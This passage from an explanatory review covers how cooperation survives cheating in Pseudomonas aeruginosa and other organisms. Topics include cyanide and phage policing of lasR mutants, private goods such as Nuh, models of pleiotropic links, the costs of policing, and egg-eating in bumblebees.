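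| | Wang and colleagues; Yan and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aeration | Shaken tubes | High and low, compared |
| Duration | Several days to several weeks | One day, then a repeat over three days |
| Altered cooperators | No RhlR, no *hcnC* or no Cio | No *hcnB* |
| Main measure | Cheaters' share and whether the culture survives | Cheaters' growth rate relative to cooperators' |
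| Test with added cyanide | Cell numbers after 16 hours in shaken tubes | Density over time with low aeration |

The results conflict most clearly at 100 micromolar cyanide, where normal cells survived 3.5 times as well as *lasR* mutants in Yan's tubes but Smith found no difference. Cyanide gas can escape more easily from a shaken tube than from a closed one, so Smith's mutants were probably exposed for longer. But Yan's cultures had more oxygen, and much of the harm to cheaters may come from reactive oxygen. Cyanide might therefore harm *lasR* mutants more than normal cells only when oxygen is plentiful. Neither group tested this by adding cyanide at both oxygen levels.

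Yan and colleagues found that hydrogen peroxide harmed *lasR* mutants more than normal cells, but *Nutrient Availability as a Mechanism for Selection of Antibiotic Tolerant Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that *lasR* mutants resist oxidative stress and consume oxygen at only 40% to 50% of the normal rate.

The explanation also requires well-aerated cultures to contain enough cyanide to poison cheaters, but Smith and colleagues found none in such cultures. Both of Yan's papers reported cyanide in casein cultures, but for the 2018 measurements the researchers grew the bacteria in tubes with rubber stoppers, which would have trapped the gas. The 2018 paper doesn't mention stoppers for the contests between cooperators and cheaters, so those tubes may have contained less cyanide.

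Smith's contests may have been too short, and may have started with too few cheaters, to show why cheaters stop at 20% to 40%. They lasted one day and started with 1% cheaters, so they measured how fast cheaters increase when rare. Smith and colleagues chose 1% because cheaters have a large advantage at that level, which makes differences easier to detect. If cooperators make more cyanide as cheaters spread, these contests would miss much of the effect. A three-day repeat also found no sign of policing, but it had only three cultures of each kind and their results varied.

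Longer experiments have a different weakness, because new mutations can appear in either type and change the result. Smith and colleagues also objected to Wang and colleagues' choice of mutants. A cooperator without RhlR makes less protease, so its culture can support fewer cheaters before it collapses. This mutant also stops making pyocyanin, a pigment that may harm cheaters, as Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues (2018) argue in *Pyocyanin Restricts Social Cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Cooperators without *hcnC* avoid both problems, but Wang and colleagues tested them against a known *lasR* mutant without a matching contest between that mutant and normal cooperators.

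Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) included normal bacteria for comparison in a later experiment, reported in *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*. They transferred cultures of the standard laboratory strain, PAO1, with and without *hcnC*, on casein. Cheaters appeared in the normal cultures after about 20 days and reached 20% to 40%. In the four cultures without *hcnC*, cheaters appeared as early as day 10 and reached higher levels, and growth soon failed. This is good evidence that losing cyanide production destabilises a PAO1 culture over several weeks. It doesn't show that cyanide works by poisoning *lasR* mutants, and the best direct test of that, by Smith and colleagues, found no effect.

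The second Yan paper appeared less than four months after Smith's, so its researchers may not have had time to respond. But Chen and colleagues also describe *lasR* mutants as sensitive to cyanide without citing Smith's results. *Pathogenicity and virulence of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a recent review, still lists cyanide among the possible punishments for cheats.

Cyanide does seem to protect cooperators from other species. Smalley, An and colleagues (2015), in *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, grew *P. aeruginosa* with *Burkholderia multivorans* in conditions where both needed protease from *P. aeruginosa*. The poisons that quorum sensing controls stopped *B. multivorans* from cheating, and cyanide was the most important in competition between the two species. Smith and colleagues think cyanide probably evolved for fighting other species or infecting hosts. If so, any effect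 on *lasR* mutants would be a by-product.

### Mutations that help cooperators

Cooperators can also hold out against cheaters by becoming better at using food. In *Non-social adaptation defers a tragedy of the commons in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2015), Asfahl, Walsh and colleagues studied mutations in *psdR*, a gene that normally restrains part of the cell's metabolism. A cell that loses *psdR* grows faster on digested casein but makes no more protease than before. These mutations appear before *lasR* mutations and spread rapidly through the population.

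A *lasR* mutant with a normal *psdR* gene can't invade a population of these improved cooperators, because although it avoids making protease, it uses the food less well. A cheater with both mutations can still invade, but the population is less burdened by cheaters than an unimproved one. The *psdR* mutation therefore delays collapse without preventing it.

If cooperators outnumber cheaters by 99 to 1, a useful new mutation is 99 times as likely to arise in a cooperator. Smith and colleagues used this to explain why the cheaters' share stalled or fell in most of their cultures after the first day, even where no bacteria made cyanide.

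These mutations make experiments that last several weeks harder to interpret. If one culture acquires a *psdR* mutation before its first cheaters appear and another acquires it later, cheaters may stay rare for longer in the first, whether or not either culture makes cyanide. Researchers need many parallel cultures, or genome sequences from each culture, to distinguish these chance differences from the effect of a deleted gene.

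*P. aeruginosa* also uses quorum sensing to control some private goods, which may be another defence against cheaters. One of these is Nuh, an enzyme that cells need to feed on adenosine. *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Feng, Kostylev and colleagues, 2019) discusses Nuh.

### A virus that kills cheaters

Some strains control cheaters without cyanide. Chen and colleagues studied one, CI27, which has lost the *hcn* genes. When they transferred five cultures of CI27 on casein, cheaters appeared after 20 days or more and never reached 10% of the population, well below their usual share in PAO1, which makes cyanide.

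The researchers found that CI27 carries seven kinds of phage, viruses that infect bacteria. These phages can lie dormant in a bacterium's chromosome, where they usually protect the cell from further infection by the same virus. Occasionally a dormant phage becomes active, multiplies and bursts the cell, releasing new viruses into the broth.

One phage, RC3, was much more dangerous to *lasR* mutants than to normal cells. The researchers grew the two types separately on casein that had already been broken down, so the mutants didn't need protease. Around days six to eight, most of the *lasR* mutants died and their broth filled with RC3, while the normal cultures stayed healthy. Mutants that also lacked the surface hairs through which RC3 enters did not die off. The mass deaths therefore depended on new infections from outside, and the dormant copy no longer protected *lasR* mutants well enough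 against them.

Chen and colleagues then put RC3 into a version of PAO1 that couldn't make cyanide. They started 11 cultures with the phage and 11 without it, each containing about 10% *lasR* mutants. All 11 cultures with RC3 were still growing when the experiment ended, while all 11 without it had collapsed, most of them after the fourth daily transfer. This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

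It's less certain that RC3 keeps cheaters below 10% in CI27 itself, because the researchers did not remove the phage from that strain to see whether cheaters increased. All three CI27 cheaters they sequenced also had *psdR* mutations. If CI27's cooperators had acquired similar mutations, these could also have helped keep cheaters rare.

Phages do not favour cooperators in general, either. Three close relatives of RC3 caused no mass deaths among *lasR* mutants, and two other phages multiply better in normal cells than in cells without quorum sensing. Chen and colleagues found sequences identical to RC3 in only two other *P. aeruginosa* strains.

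RC3 works much as cyanide does in Wang's account. In both cases, a harmful agent spreads through the shared broth, and a cell that loses LasR also loses its resistance. But RC3 is a virus, and it benefits from killing the cheaters because it multiplies inside them. CI27 cells without RhlR survived, so RC3 also doesn't depend on the second quorum-sensing system.

### How much depends on the strain

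Most of the evidence for policing comes from PAO1, a strain that may be unusually stable. It carries a broken copy of the gene *mexS*, probably because it was exposed to an antibiotic before researchers isolated it. The defect leaves the regulator MexT permanently active, which dampens the second quorum-sensing system.

In *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation*, Bellamoroso, Kostylev and colleagues (2026) repaired *mexS* in some PAO1 cells and deleted *mexT* in others. They transferred these strains on casein for up to 30 days, along with ordinary PAO1 and another common strain, PA14.

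| Strain | Cultures that died out | Median share of cheaters on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PAO1 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6% |
| PAO1 without *mexT* | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6% |
| PAO1 with repaired *mexS* | 5 of 6 (83%) | 37% |
| PA14 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 94% |

Each strain had only six cultures, so any single comparison between strains could partly reflect luck. In the other three strains combined, 14 of 18 cultures died out, compared with 1 of 6 for ordinary PAO1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

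The altered PAO1 strains collapsed more often even though they made about 30 times as much pyocyanin, one of the poisons that may restrain cheaters. Their more active second system also increases protease production. Bellamoroso and colleagues suggest that cheaters could exploit these strains more easily because the strains cooperated more and so carried a greater burden. In the inequality above, the extra poison may have harmed cheaters more (L₁), but by less than they gained from avoiding the extra burden (g + c).

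Small differences in method also seem to matter. An earlier group found that PA14 cultures could survive with up to 99% cheaters, but five of the six PA14 cultures that Bellamoroso and colleagues grew died out between days 7 and 15. They attribute the discrepancy to subtle differences in conditions. Similar differences could explain some of the disagreement over cyanide.

The skim-milk test can also misidentify cheaters. Many of the colonies without halos in the altered strains had the same mutation, V226I, which changes one amino acid in LasR. These cells look like ordinary *lasR* mutants when grown alone, but alongside normal cells they switch on part of the second quorum-sensing system. When grown with both normal bacteria and ordinary *lasR* mutants, they rose from 5% to about 75% of the population in two days, while the ordinary mutants' share barely changed.

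In some cultures where V226I appeared, colonies without halos became common and then nearly vanished, and a few of these cultures lasted the full 30 days. All three cheaters that Chen and colleagues sequenced from CI27 had the same mutation. It also occurs outside these experiments, in 97 of the 1,870 LasR sequences from patients and the environment that differ from PAO1's by a single amino acid.

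## Can cheating cost the cheater something even when no one punishes it?

When a *P. aeruginosa* cell loses LasR, it stops making most of its shared protease, but it also loses some enzymes that benefit only itself. This metabolic constraint applies whether or not its neighbours make cyanide. *Bacterial quorum sensing and metabolic incentives to cooperate* (Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg, 2012) reported that losing these private goods can restrain cheaters, and suggested that this is why quorum sensing controls them at all.

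### Food that neighbours can't provide

The best-known of these private goods is Nuh, an enzyme that lets a cell feed on adenosine, a component of RNA. According to *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods* (Schuster, Sexton and Hense, 2017), Nuh sits between the cell's two membranes and splits adenosine into ribose (a sugar) and adenine (a nitrogen-rich compound). The cell then takes in both. Quorum sensing increases the amount of Nuh about fivefold, so a *lasR* mutant grows poorly on adenosine.

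When Dandekar and colleagues grew the bacteria on both casein and adenosine, *lasR* mutants stayed much rarer than on casein alone. Mutants can use casein that their neighbours have digested, but they have to digest adenosine themselves.

How much a cheater privately loses depends on the food available. In broth without adenosine, a cell that makes little Nuh loses nothing. Schuster and colleagues point out that cheaters were restrained in the 2012 experiments only when the broth contained a lot of adenosine.

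Feng and colleagues later tracked the invasion by mixing *lasR* mutants with normal cells in broth containing 1% casein. Mutants that started at 1% of the population reached 24% in a day, and those that started at 10% reached 17% in 12 hours. The mutants gained most while the culture was growing quickly. By 60 hours, they had reached 27% and 56% respectively, mainly because normal cells were dying faster than mutants as the broth became alkaline. Researchers can therefore find different shares of cheaters just because they counted at different times.

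In broth with 0.75% casein and 0.75% adenosine, the mutants did not invade from either starting share. This supports metabolic constraint, but the details fit it less well. Early in the experiment, mutants were about as numerous with adenosine as without it. The difference appeared after growth had stopped, when mutants in the adenosine broth died faster than normal cells. A cell that can't use a food should grow more slowly, but it's not clear why it should die sooner. Feng and colleagues ruled out alkalinity as the cause and suspected that another mechanism was also at work.

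Another of their experiments is harder to explain. Ordinary PAO1 cells take about 45 hours to double on adenosine, but the researchers had a variant that doubles in five because it carries ten copies of a stretch of DNA that includes the gene for Nuh. They deleted *lasR* from this variant. The new mutant grew as well on adenosine alone as its parent did when each was cultured separately, so it seemed to have lost no private benefit. But when the two grew together on adenosine, the mutant's share fell immediately and stayed low.

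Metabolic constraint can't easily explain this, because lacking a private good should harm a cell equally whether or not it has neighbours. The parent cells may have been harming the mutants, which would be policing. Alternatively, the mutants may have had a weakness that didn't show when they were tested alone. The researchers ran that test in small wells and measured how cloudy the broth became, whereas they grew the mixtures in shaken cultures and counted living cells.

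### A failed repeat

Schuster and colleagues had already tried and failed to confirm the adenosine effect. They started cultures with about 1% *lasR* mutants and gave them casein, adenosine or both, at the concentrations Dandekar's group had used. Adenosine alone favoured neither the mutants nor the wild type. When they added it to casein, the mutants increased just as much as on casein alone.

They had expected this result because *P. aeruginosa* absorbs ribose poorly, so when adenosine is plentiful, its growth should depend on how fast it absorbs ribose rather than on how much Nuh it has. They suggested that the populations in the 2012 experiments had evolved to live mainly on adenosine. Bacteria that no longer depend on casein have little need for protease, so a cell gains little by not making it.

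Feng and colleagues replied that a change of diet would remove the mutants' advantage without putting them at a disadvantage, whereas in their cultures the mutants of the fast-growing variant declined relative to their parent when the two grew together on adenosine. This answers the proposed explanation well, but it doesn't account for the failed repeat, which might be due to timing. In Feng's ordinary strains, adenosine reduced the number of mutants only late in the experiment, so an earlier count could have missed the effect.

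### Why quorum sensing might control a private good

Even if adenosine restrains cheaters, quorum sensing may have come to control Nuh for another reason, and Schuster and colleagues argue that any such restraint is a by-product. Adenosine is probably most plentiful where cells have been damaged, as in an infection or a fight with other microbes. Quorum sensing also switches on toxins and enzymes that break other cells open. A dense population is therefore likely to encounter adenosine soon, and a cell that already has Nuh can use it immediately.

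Suppose a cell gains 2 units from having the enzyme ready, but only 1 from making it after detecting adenosine. A dedicated adenosine sensor uses 0.3 units, and the existing quorum-sensing system uses 0.1. The sensor then yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and quorum sensing yields 2p − 0.1, where p is the chance that a dense population encounters adenosine. Quorum sensing is better whenever p is above 0.4, even if no cheater ever appears.

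Nuh may not be an entirely private good, either. It works outside the inner membrane, so some of the adenine and ribose it produces could leak out and feed neighbouring cells. More neighbours would benefit in a dense population, which would be another reason to control Nuh by quorum sensing.

The origin of the link between quorum sensing and Nuh matters mainly for how long the link will last, as with legume sanctions. If quorum sensing is also the most efficient way to control Nuh, selection will maintain the link even if there are no cheaters. Otherwise, a cell that controlled Nuh separately might do just as well.

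### What a link adds to Hamilton's rule

To find out when pleiotropic links like this one protect cooperation, dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, modelled a population divided into groups of N cells. A cooperator pays a cost c to make a public good worth b in total, which the group shares equally, so each member gets b/N. If r is the relatedness within groups, cooperation spreads when

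r(N − 1)b/N − (c − b/N) > 0.

The first term is the benefit to the rest of the group, weighted by relatedness. The term in brackets is the net cost to the cooperator, who gets back a share of what it makes.

Now suppose that any cell that stops cooperating also loses a private good worth d. Cooperation then spreads when

r(N − 1)b/N − (c − b/N) + d > 0.

In groups of ten cells (N = 10) with low relatedness (r = 0.1), b = 1 and c = 0.3, the benefit to relatives is 0.09 and the net cost is 0.2. The total is −0.11, so cheaters win. If cheaters also lose a private good worth 0.4, the total rises to +0.29 and cooperators win, as they would with any private loss above 0.11. If the private good is essential for life, relatedness no longer matters, because a cell that stops cooperating leaves no offspring.

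However, the second inequality can hold even when the trait is not helpful. The table changes only the trait's effect on the group.

| Effect of the trait on the group | b | Total without a link | Total with a link (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1 | −0.11 | +0.29 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Harms | −0.2 | −0.34 | +0.06 |

A strong enough link can therefore preserve a trait that harms everyone, including the cell that has it, because losing the trait would harm that cell even more. For example, it could keep a cell making an antibiotic to which it isn't resistant. Similarly, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment in human societies can stabilise cooperation "or anything else".

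### Breaking the link

So far, the model assumes that a cell keeps both traits or loses both, but in real bacteria a mutation might separate them. To test this, dos Santos and colleagues simulated 100 groups that each began with ten cells, grew for ten generations and then mixed to form new groups. They repeated this cycle for up to 100,000 generations and made the private good essential, which gives the link its best chance of working.

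Once mutations could break the link between the private and public goods, the link no longer protected cooperation. Cooperation spread only under the conditions where it would have spread without the link. A cheater could evolve in two steps. First, a mutation put the private good under separate control. The cell lost nothing, because it still made both goods. Later, a mutation in one of its descendants stopped production of the public good, leaving a cheater that still had the private good.

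Separate control might even be an advantage. Schuster and colleagues point out that a cell that controls a private good independently can make it whenever it is useful, even in a sparse population. In their model, cells with separate control replace cells with linked control for this reason, and cheaters then replace the cells with separate control.

Such a link has broken at least once during evolution in the laboratory. In an experiment by Gurney and colleagues, described by dos Santos and colleagues, *P. aeruginosa* rewired its quorum sensing, stopped making a shared product but kept making a private one, and then outcompeted cooperators.

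Some links should be harder to break. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, about 20% of the cells in a group die to form a stalk that holds up the rest, which become spores. Cells with a broken *dimA* gene ignore the signal to become stalk, so they should be overrepresented among the spores. But when they are mixed with normal cells, they are excluded from the spores. A single gene seems to control both the response to the signal and entry into the spores, so a simple change in gene regulation would not separate the two. Overlapping genes could also make links hard to break, and dos Santos and colleagues suggest this is one reason an earlier simulation by Frénoy and colleagues found that links did help cooperation survive.

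The amoeba hardly needs a link, though, because relatedness within its groups averages 0.98. dos Santos and colleagues think that cooperation may favour links, rather than the reverse. Where relatedness is high, cheaters eventually lose but still burden their group, an effect called cheater load. A cooperator avoids this burden if its mutant offspring can't succeed by cheating. In the simulations, cooperators with a link became more common than those without one when both relatedness and the benefit of cooperating were high.

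A link between a public and a private good may be a coincidence, allow efficient regulation, protect cooperation that would otherwise fail, or reduce the damage that cheaters do where cooperation is already secure. Dos Santos and colleagues consider efficiency the most likely reason in bacteria. They propose a test that would keep relatedness low for many generations. Cooperation should persist if the link sustains it, but both should disappear if cooperation sustains the link.

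### Groups that last longer

In *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022) objected that groups in the 2018 simulations broke up too soon. Even a group that starts from a single cell will eventually produce cheaters by mutation, and the longer the group lasts, the more time those cheaters have to spread.

In the model, a group grows from one cell to 200 and then stays at that size as new cells replace those that die. Each division has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling a given trait. The strength of the link is the chance that a mutation disabling either the public or the private trait also disables the other. Without a link, cheaters made up 25% of the average group by about day 25. When half of these mutations disabled both traits, cheaters took until day 40 to reach 25%. When all of them did, cheaters were still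 below 25% at day 50.

A rough calculation shows why lifespan matters. Cells in the model live for about a day, so a group of 200 goes through about 10,000 divisions in 50 days. At one mutation per 10,000 divisions, about one new cheater should appear in that time. If the group has a full link, a cheater needs two mutations in the same line of cells, one to break the link and another to stop cooperating, and most groups will die before that happens.

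Groups full of cheaters die sooner and start fewer new groups, so selection favours groups with a link. The link spread even when mutations could break it and when maintaining it reduced fitness. Under some conditions, cooperation persisted with the link but almost disappeared without it. This contradicts the claim that links protect cooperation only where kinship already does. When Bentley and colleagues let groups live longer in the 2018 model, links increased cooperation there too.

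The two models' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a link slows the rise of cheaters within a group, and in Bentley's model neither cooperation nor the link evolves when relatedness is close to zero. In such mixed groups, natural selection does not favor keeping a link that mutation can break. The dispute is about groups of close relatives, and the answer depends on how many times their cells divide before the group breaks up. Bentley and colleagues estimate that links start to matter after 5,000 to 10,000 divisions, or more if mutations are rarer. A bacterial colony can contain 10 billion cells, but bacteria often have low mutation rates, which raise that threshold, and different strains may mix in one colony, which lowers relatedness.

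For Bentley and colleagues, the best evidence comes from cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body. In animals, uncontrolled growth is linked in many ways to the loss of something the cell needs. Losing the retinoblastoma gene, which restrains division, can make a cell destroy itself, and mutations that activate the growth-promoting *ras* genes can permanently stop a cell from dividing. Some of these safeguards depend on immune cells or neighbouring cells, so they are partly policing. Tumours still arise, so the safeguards can fail.

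### Do cooperative genes have more links?

If selection favours genetic links that protect cooperation, genes for public goods should affect more traits than genes for private goods. *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci* (Scott, 2022) tested this in *P. aeruginosa* by comparing 41 cooperative genes with 274 private ones, all controlled by quorum sensing, on three measures of how widespread each gene's effects are.

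| Measure | Cooperative genes compared with private genes |
|---|---|
| Predicted interactions between the gene's protein and others | About 65 more on average |
| Biological processes in which the gene has a known role | Typically two rather than one |
| Range of conditions in which the gene is active | About 18% wider |

The pattern was weaker among genes for antibiotic resistance and for collecting iron. The cooperative ones had more protein interactions but did not differ on the other two measures. There were fewer of these genes, so Scott may have missed a real difference.

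Quorum sensing controls both kinds of gene in the main comparison, so shared control alone can't explain the difference between them. But the measures don't show that a cell which loses a cooperative gene also loses something it needs. As Scott acknowledges, they also can't show whether the links protect cooperation or result from it.

### Cooperation that costs little

A cheater that stops making a public good without losing its private goods still has to gain something by cheating. Mitri and Foster (2016) measured that gain in *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation*. LasR controls 89 genes, including *lasB*, which makes elastase, the main protease. A cell that loses only *lasB* stops making elastase but keeps Nuh and its other private goods, so it should be the ideal cheater.

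The researchers grew normal cells with either *lasB* or *lasR* mutants for 48 hours, both in broth that required elastase and in broth that didn't. The *lasR* mutants outgrew normal cells in both broths, but the *lasB* mutants did so in neither. Elastase alone seems to take so few resources to make that a cell gains almost nothing by not making it, whereas a cell that loses LasR saves the resources needed for many products at once. The *lasR* mutation therefore gives cheaters a growth advantage but also deprives them of the private goods that *lasB* mutants keep.

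Even a tiny growth advantage may be enough for cheaters to spread over a longer period. In the model that Mitri and Foster fitted to their data, *lasR* mutants grow 10% faster than normal cells and *lasB* mutants 0.2% faster. On growth rate alone, *lasR* mutants would double their numbers relative to normal cells in about 14 hours, and *lasB* mutants in about a month. A 48-hour experiment couldn't detect the *lasB* mutants' advantage, but natural selection could act on it. Even so, researchers have rarely found *lasB* mutants in nature, while *lasR* mutants are common. Many of the *lasR* mutants come from the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where the bacteria may not need the genes that LasR controls. If they don't, losing the private goods would do them little harm.

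Cells can also limit the burden of cooperation by cooperating only when they have resources to spare. *P. aeruginosa* secretes rhamnolipids, soap-like compounds that wet a surface so that the colony can slide across it. This movement, called swarming, lets a colony reach more food and grow to about seven times the size of one that can't swarm. Rhamnolipids contain a lot of carbon, and a cell can secrete more than 20% of its own mass in them. Any nearby cell can use them, so they look easy to exploit.

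Yet cells that make no rhamnolipids don't spread among normal ones. *A molecular mechanism that stabilizes cooperative secretions in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Xavier, Kim and Foster, 2011) attributes this to "metabolic prudence". Normal cells make rhamnolipids when a shortage of nitrogen limits their growth and they have more carbon than they can use, so making rhamnolipids does little to slow their growth. When the researchers engineered cells to make rhamnolipids all the time, non-producers quickly replaced them.

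Metabolic constraint increases what a cheater loses (L), whereas metabolic prudence reduces what it gains (g). In the earlier example of the detection rule, deterring cheating that brought a 20% gain required a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the penalty rates for cheaters and cooperators. If prudence cuts the gain to 2%, a gap of just over 4 points is enough. If it cuts the gain to zero, cheating has no advantage even without enforcement.

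*Integration of Metabolic and Quorum Sensing Signals Governing the Decision to Cooperate* (Boyle, Monaco and colleagues, 2015) measured how closely the cells match rhamnolipid production to their nutrient supply. While nutrients were plentiful, the rhamnolipid genes became gradually more active as the population became denser. The genes switched off abruptly when carbon ran out, but the cells could keep them active when nitrogen or iron ran short.

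Boyle, Monaco and colleagues (2017), in *Metabolism and the Evolution of Social Behavior*, disrupted this control by deleting *cbrA*, a gene that helps balance carbon and nitrogen. The altered cells made too much rhamnolipid and grew slowly. They could barely swarm alone, but they helped non-producers swarm, which reduced their own fitness. The researchers then let six populations of altered cells evolve on swarming plates for a week, without adding any non-producers.

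New mutants took over all six populations within days, and by the fourth day every population could swarm well again. The successful mutants still made rhamnolipids. All 20 sequenced at the end had mutations affecting one of two other metabolic regulators, *crc* or *hfq*. When the researchers tested one mutant of each kind, the *hfq* mutant helped non-producers without any disadvantage to itself, while the *crc* mutant was still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than the altered cells had. Selection had reduced the disadvantage of cooperating without eliminating cooperation. But the mutants also grew faster than the altered cells, and this alone might explain why they spread.

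Most of these measurements of gene activity come from well-mixed liquid, where every cell has access to the same nutrients. *Spatial-temporal dynamics of a microbial cooperative behavior resistant to cheating* reports that the rhamnolipid genes behave differently in colonies on a surface, where their activity closely follows the colony's growth rate and changes when extra quorum-sensing signal is added. Cheaters still did not outcompete cooperators when the signal was added, although it might have been expected to help cheaters by making cells overproduce.

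## Who bears the cost of policing, and what keeps the enforcers honest?

Unlike metabolic constraint, policing needs an enforcer. An enforcer spends time and energy and may get hurt, while every cooperator in the group benefits from having fewer cheaters. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment is therefore itself a public good, and that cooperators who don't punish can exploit those who do, a problem called second-order free riding.

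Suppose a group contains ten cooperators and a cheater. One cooperator spends 2 units to stop the cheater, which saves each of the ten 1 unit. The cooperators gain 8 units overall, but the enforcer ends up 1 unit worse off than if nobody had acted, while the other nine each end up 1 unit better off. Punishing the nine for their inaction raises the same problem, because whoever punishes them must also spend something to do it.

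### Mutual policing

In 1995 the biologist Steven Frank published a model of how policing could evolve anyway, which he explains in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003). Members of a group compete for a shared resource and can also invest in stopping each other from competing. An individual's fitness is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄],

where a is its investment in policing, z is how selfishly it competes, and ā and z̄ are the group averages. The first factor is the vigour it has left after paying for policing (at a rate c) and for competing (at a rate d). The second is its share of the resource. Members divide a fraction ā equally and compete for the rest, which goes to them in proportion to their selfishness. The third is the success of the whole group, which falls as unpoliced selfishness rises.

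Without policing, and if selfishness does the individual no direct harm (d = 0), fitness is (z/z̄)(1 − z̄). Let r be an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, so that r is 1/n in a group of n unrelated members. A more selfish individual gets a larger share, but a fraction r of any increase in its selfishness also appears in the group average, which reduces both its share and the group's success. These effects balance at z = 1 − r, where everyone has a fitness of r.

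Now let an individual invest a small amount a in policing. The group average rises by ra, which improves the group's success by ra(1 − r). The individual also loses a fraction ca of its fitness, which is r, so it pays car. Policing spreads when the gain exceeds the cost, and dividing both by ra gives

r < 1 − c.

Low relatedness therefore favours policing. Unrelated members are more selfish, so there is more selfishness to suppress, and their fitness is already so low that policing takes little away from it. The table shows this for c = 0.5 and an individual that invests a = 0.1 in policing, which uses up 5% of its vigour.

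| | Ten unrelated members (r = 0.1) | Close relatives (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness without policing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Everyone's fitness without policing | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Group success with the policing | 0.109 | 0.909 |
| Policer's fitness | 0.104 | 0.864 |

Second-order free riding still occurs among the ten unrelated members. The nine who don't police have a fitness of 0.109, compared with the policer's 0.104. Policing spreads anyway because most non-policers belong to groups without a policer, where their fitness is only 0.1, lower than the policer's.

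More policing doesn't always make individuals less selfish. If they lose nothing by competing, they respond to policing by competing harder, because policing will defeat some of their effort. In Frank's model, selfishness can rise so far that the group would collapse if the policing stopped. If they do lose something by competing, strict policing makes competing a waste of effort, and selfishness is greatest at intermediate levels of policing.

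El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned several of Frank's assumptions. In his equation, policing takes a fraction of the policer's fitness, so it costs very little in a group that is already doing badly. When they removed this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple calculation shows why. If policing costs a fixed amount C per unit, whatever the state of the group, it spreads when

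r(1 − r) > C.

With C = 0.16, policing spreads only if r is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below that range, too little of the benefit returns to the policer and its relatives, and above it, there is too little selfishness to suppress. If C is more than 0.25, policing never spreads, whatever the value of r.

Frank also assumed that policing could undo all the damage that selfishness does to a group. El Mouden and her colleagues found that if it can't, full policing doesn't evolve. Policing also evolved less easily in large groups and when relatives competed with each other. It persisted more easily than it spread when rare, so a species may still police under conditions in which policing could not have started.

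### Enforcers that gain

Enforcement is easier to explain if the enforcer benefits more than its neighbours do, or pays less. In a second model, Frank considered cooperators that expel cheaters at some risk to themselves and then live in a more cooperative group. Policing spreads from zero when

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d),

where c now measures the cost of expelling cheaters, d is the fraction of fitness that cooperating costs, and K is the importance of the time after the expulsion relative to the time before it. With d = 0.3, r = 0.1 and K = 1, c must be below about 0.29. If the later period matters three times as much, the limit rises to about 0.86. Enforcers therefore have more reason to act in groups that will stay together for a long time.

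However, a private benefit may not be enough to make enforcement common. Henrich and Boyd note that even when punishers gain more than they lose, punishment can't exceed a modest frequency. Once a group has a few punishers, its other members can leave the work to them. How much each punisher loses also depends on how many act together. Scientific American's *punishing cheaters* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which cooperators come out ahead as long as enough of them join in punishing.

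Strong individuals can often police at little loss to themselves. In Frank's model, policing has an effective cost of c/k for an individual with k times the average resources. Frank (1996) found that with even small differences in vigour, stronger individuals police much more and weaker ones soon stop altogether. According to Ågren and colleagues, for example, breeding male superb fairy-wrens punish helpers that researchers have temporarily kept from helping.

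A host benefits most clearly from enforcement when a cheating partner harms it directly. A legume that cuts off a useless nodule saves carbon, whatever other plants do. But some kinds of enforcement don't benefit the host immediately. For example, a host could randomise which of its microbes pass to the next host, so that none gains by outcompeting its neighbours. Frank points out that this would help hosts only after the microbes had evolved to compete less. Selection would favour such a host only if groups of related hosts shared microbes and competed with other groups for long enough.

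Chromosomes compete in a similar way. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each member of a pair of chromosomes normally has an equal chance of being passed on. Some genes break this rule and spread even if they bring harmful genes with them. A gene elsewhere that restores the equal chance benefits immediately, without sacrificing itself for the others, because it is then inherited less often with the harmful genes.

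### Bumblebees that eat their rivals' eggs

Policing can also begin as competition between cheaters. *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing* (Zanette, Miller and colleagues, 2012) studied ten colonies of the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*. Queens of this species mate once, so a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, and relatedness doesn't explain why she would police other workers' reproduction.

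Late in the colony's life, when workers began to lay, they produced 69% of the eggs, but only about 7% of their eggs survived. Genetic tests showed that workers' sons made up about 9% of adult males. The queen ate 49% of the eggs that disappeared, workers seen laying eggs ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%.

Many of these enforcers were cheaters themselves, or about to become so. Of the 22 workers that researchers saw eating eggs and later dissected, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 other workers. Workers that laid eggs also ate older eggs, which were about 25 minutes old on average, compared with about 8 minutes for the other workers. A worker that destroys her rivals' eggs leaves less competition for her own sons, so she benefits even if the colony gains nothing.

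Other explanations fit less well. Queen-laid and worker-laid eggs both hatched about 60% of the time in an incubator, so the bees weren't just removing dead eggs. In an earlier experiment, reproduction by workers did little or no harm to the colony's output, so policing could do little to raise it.

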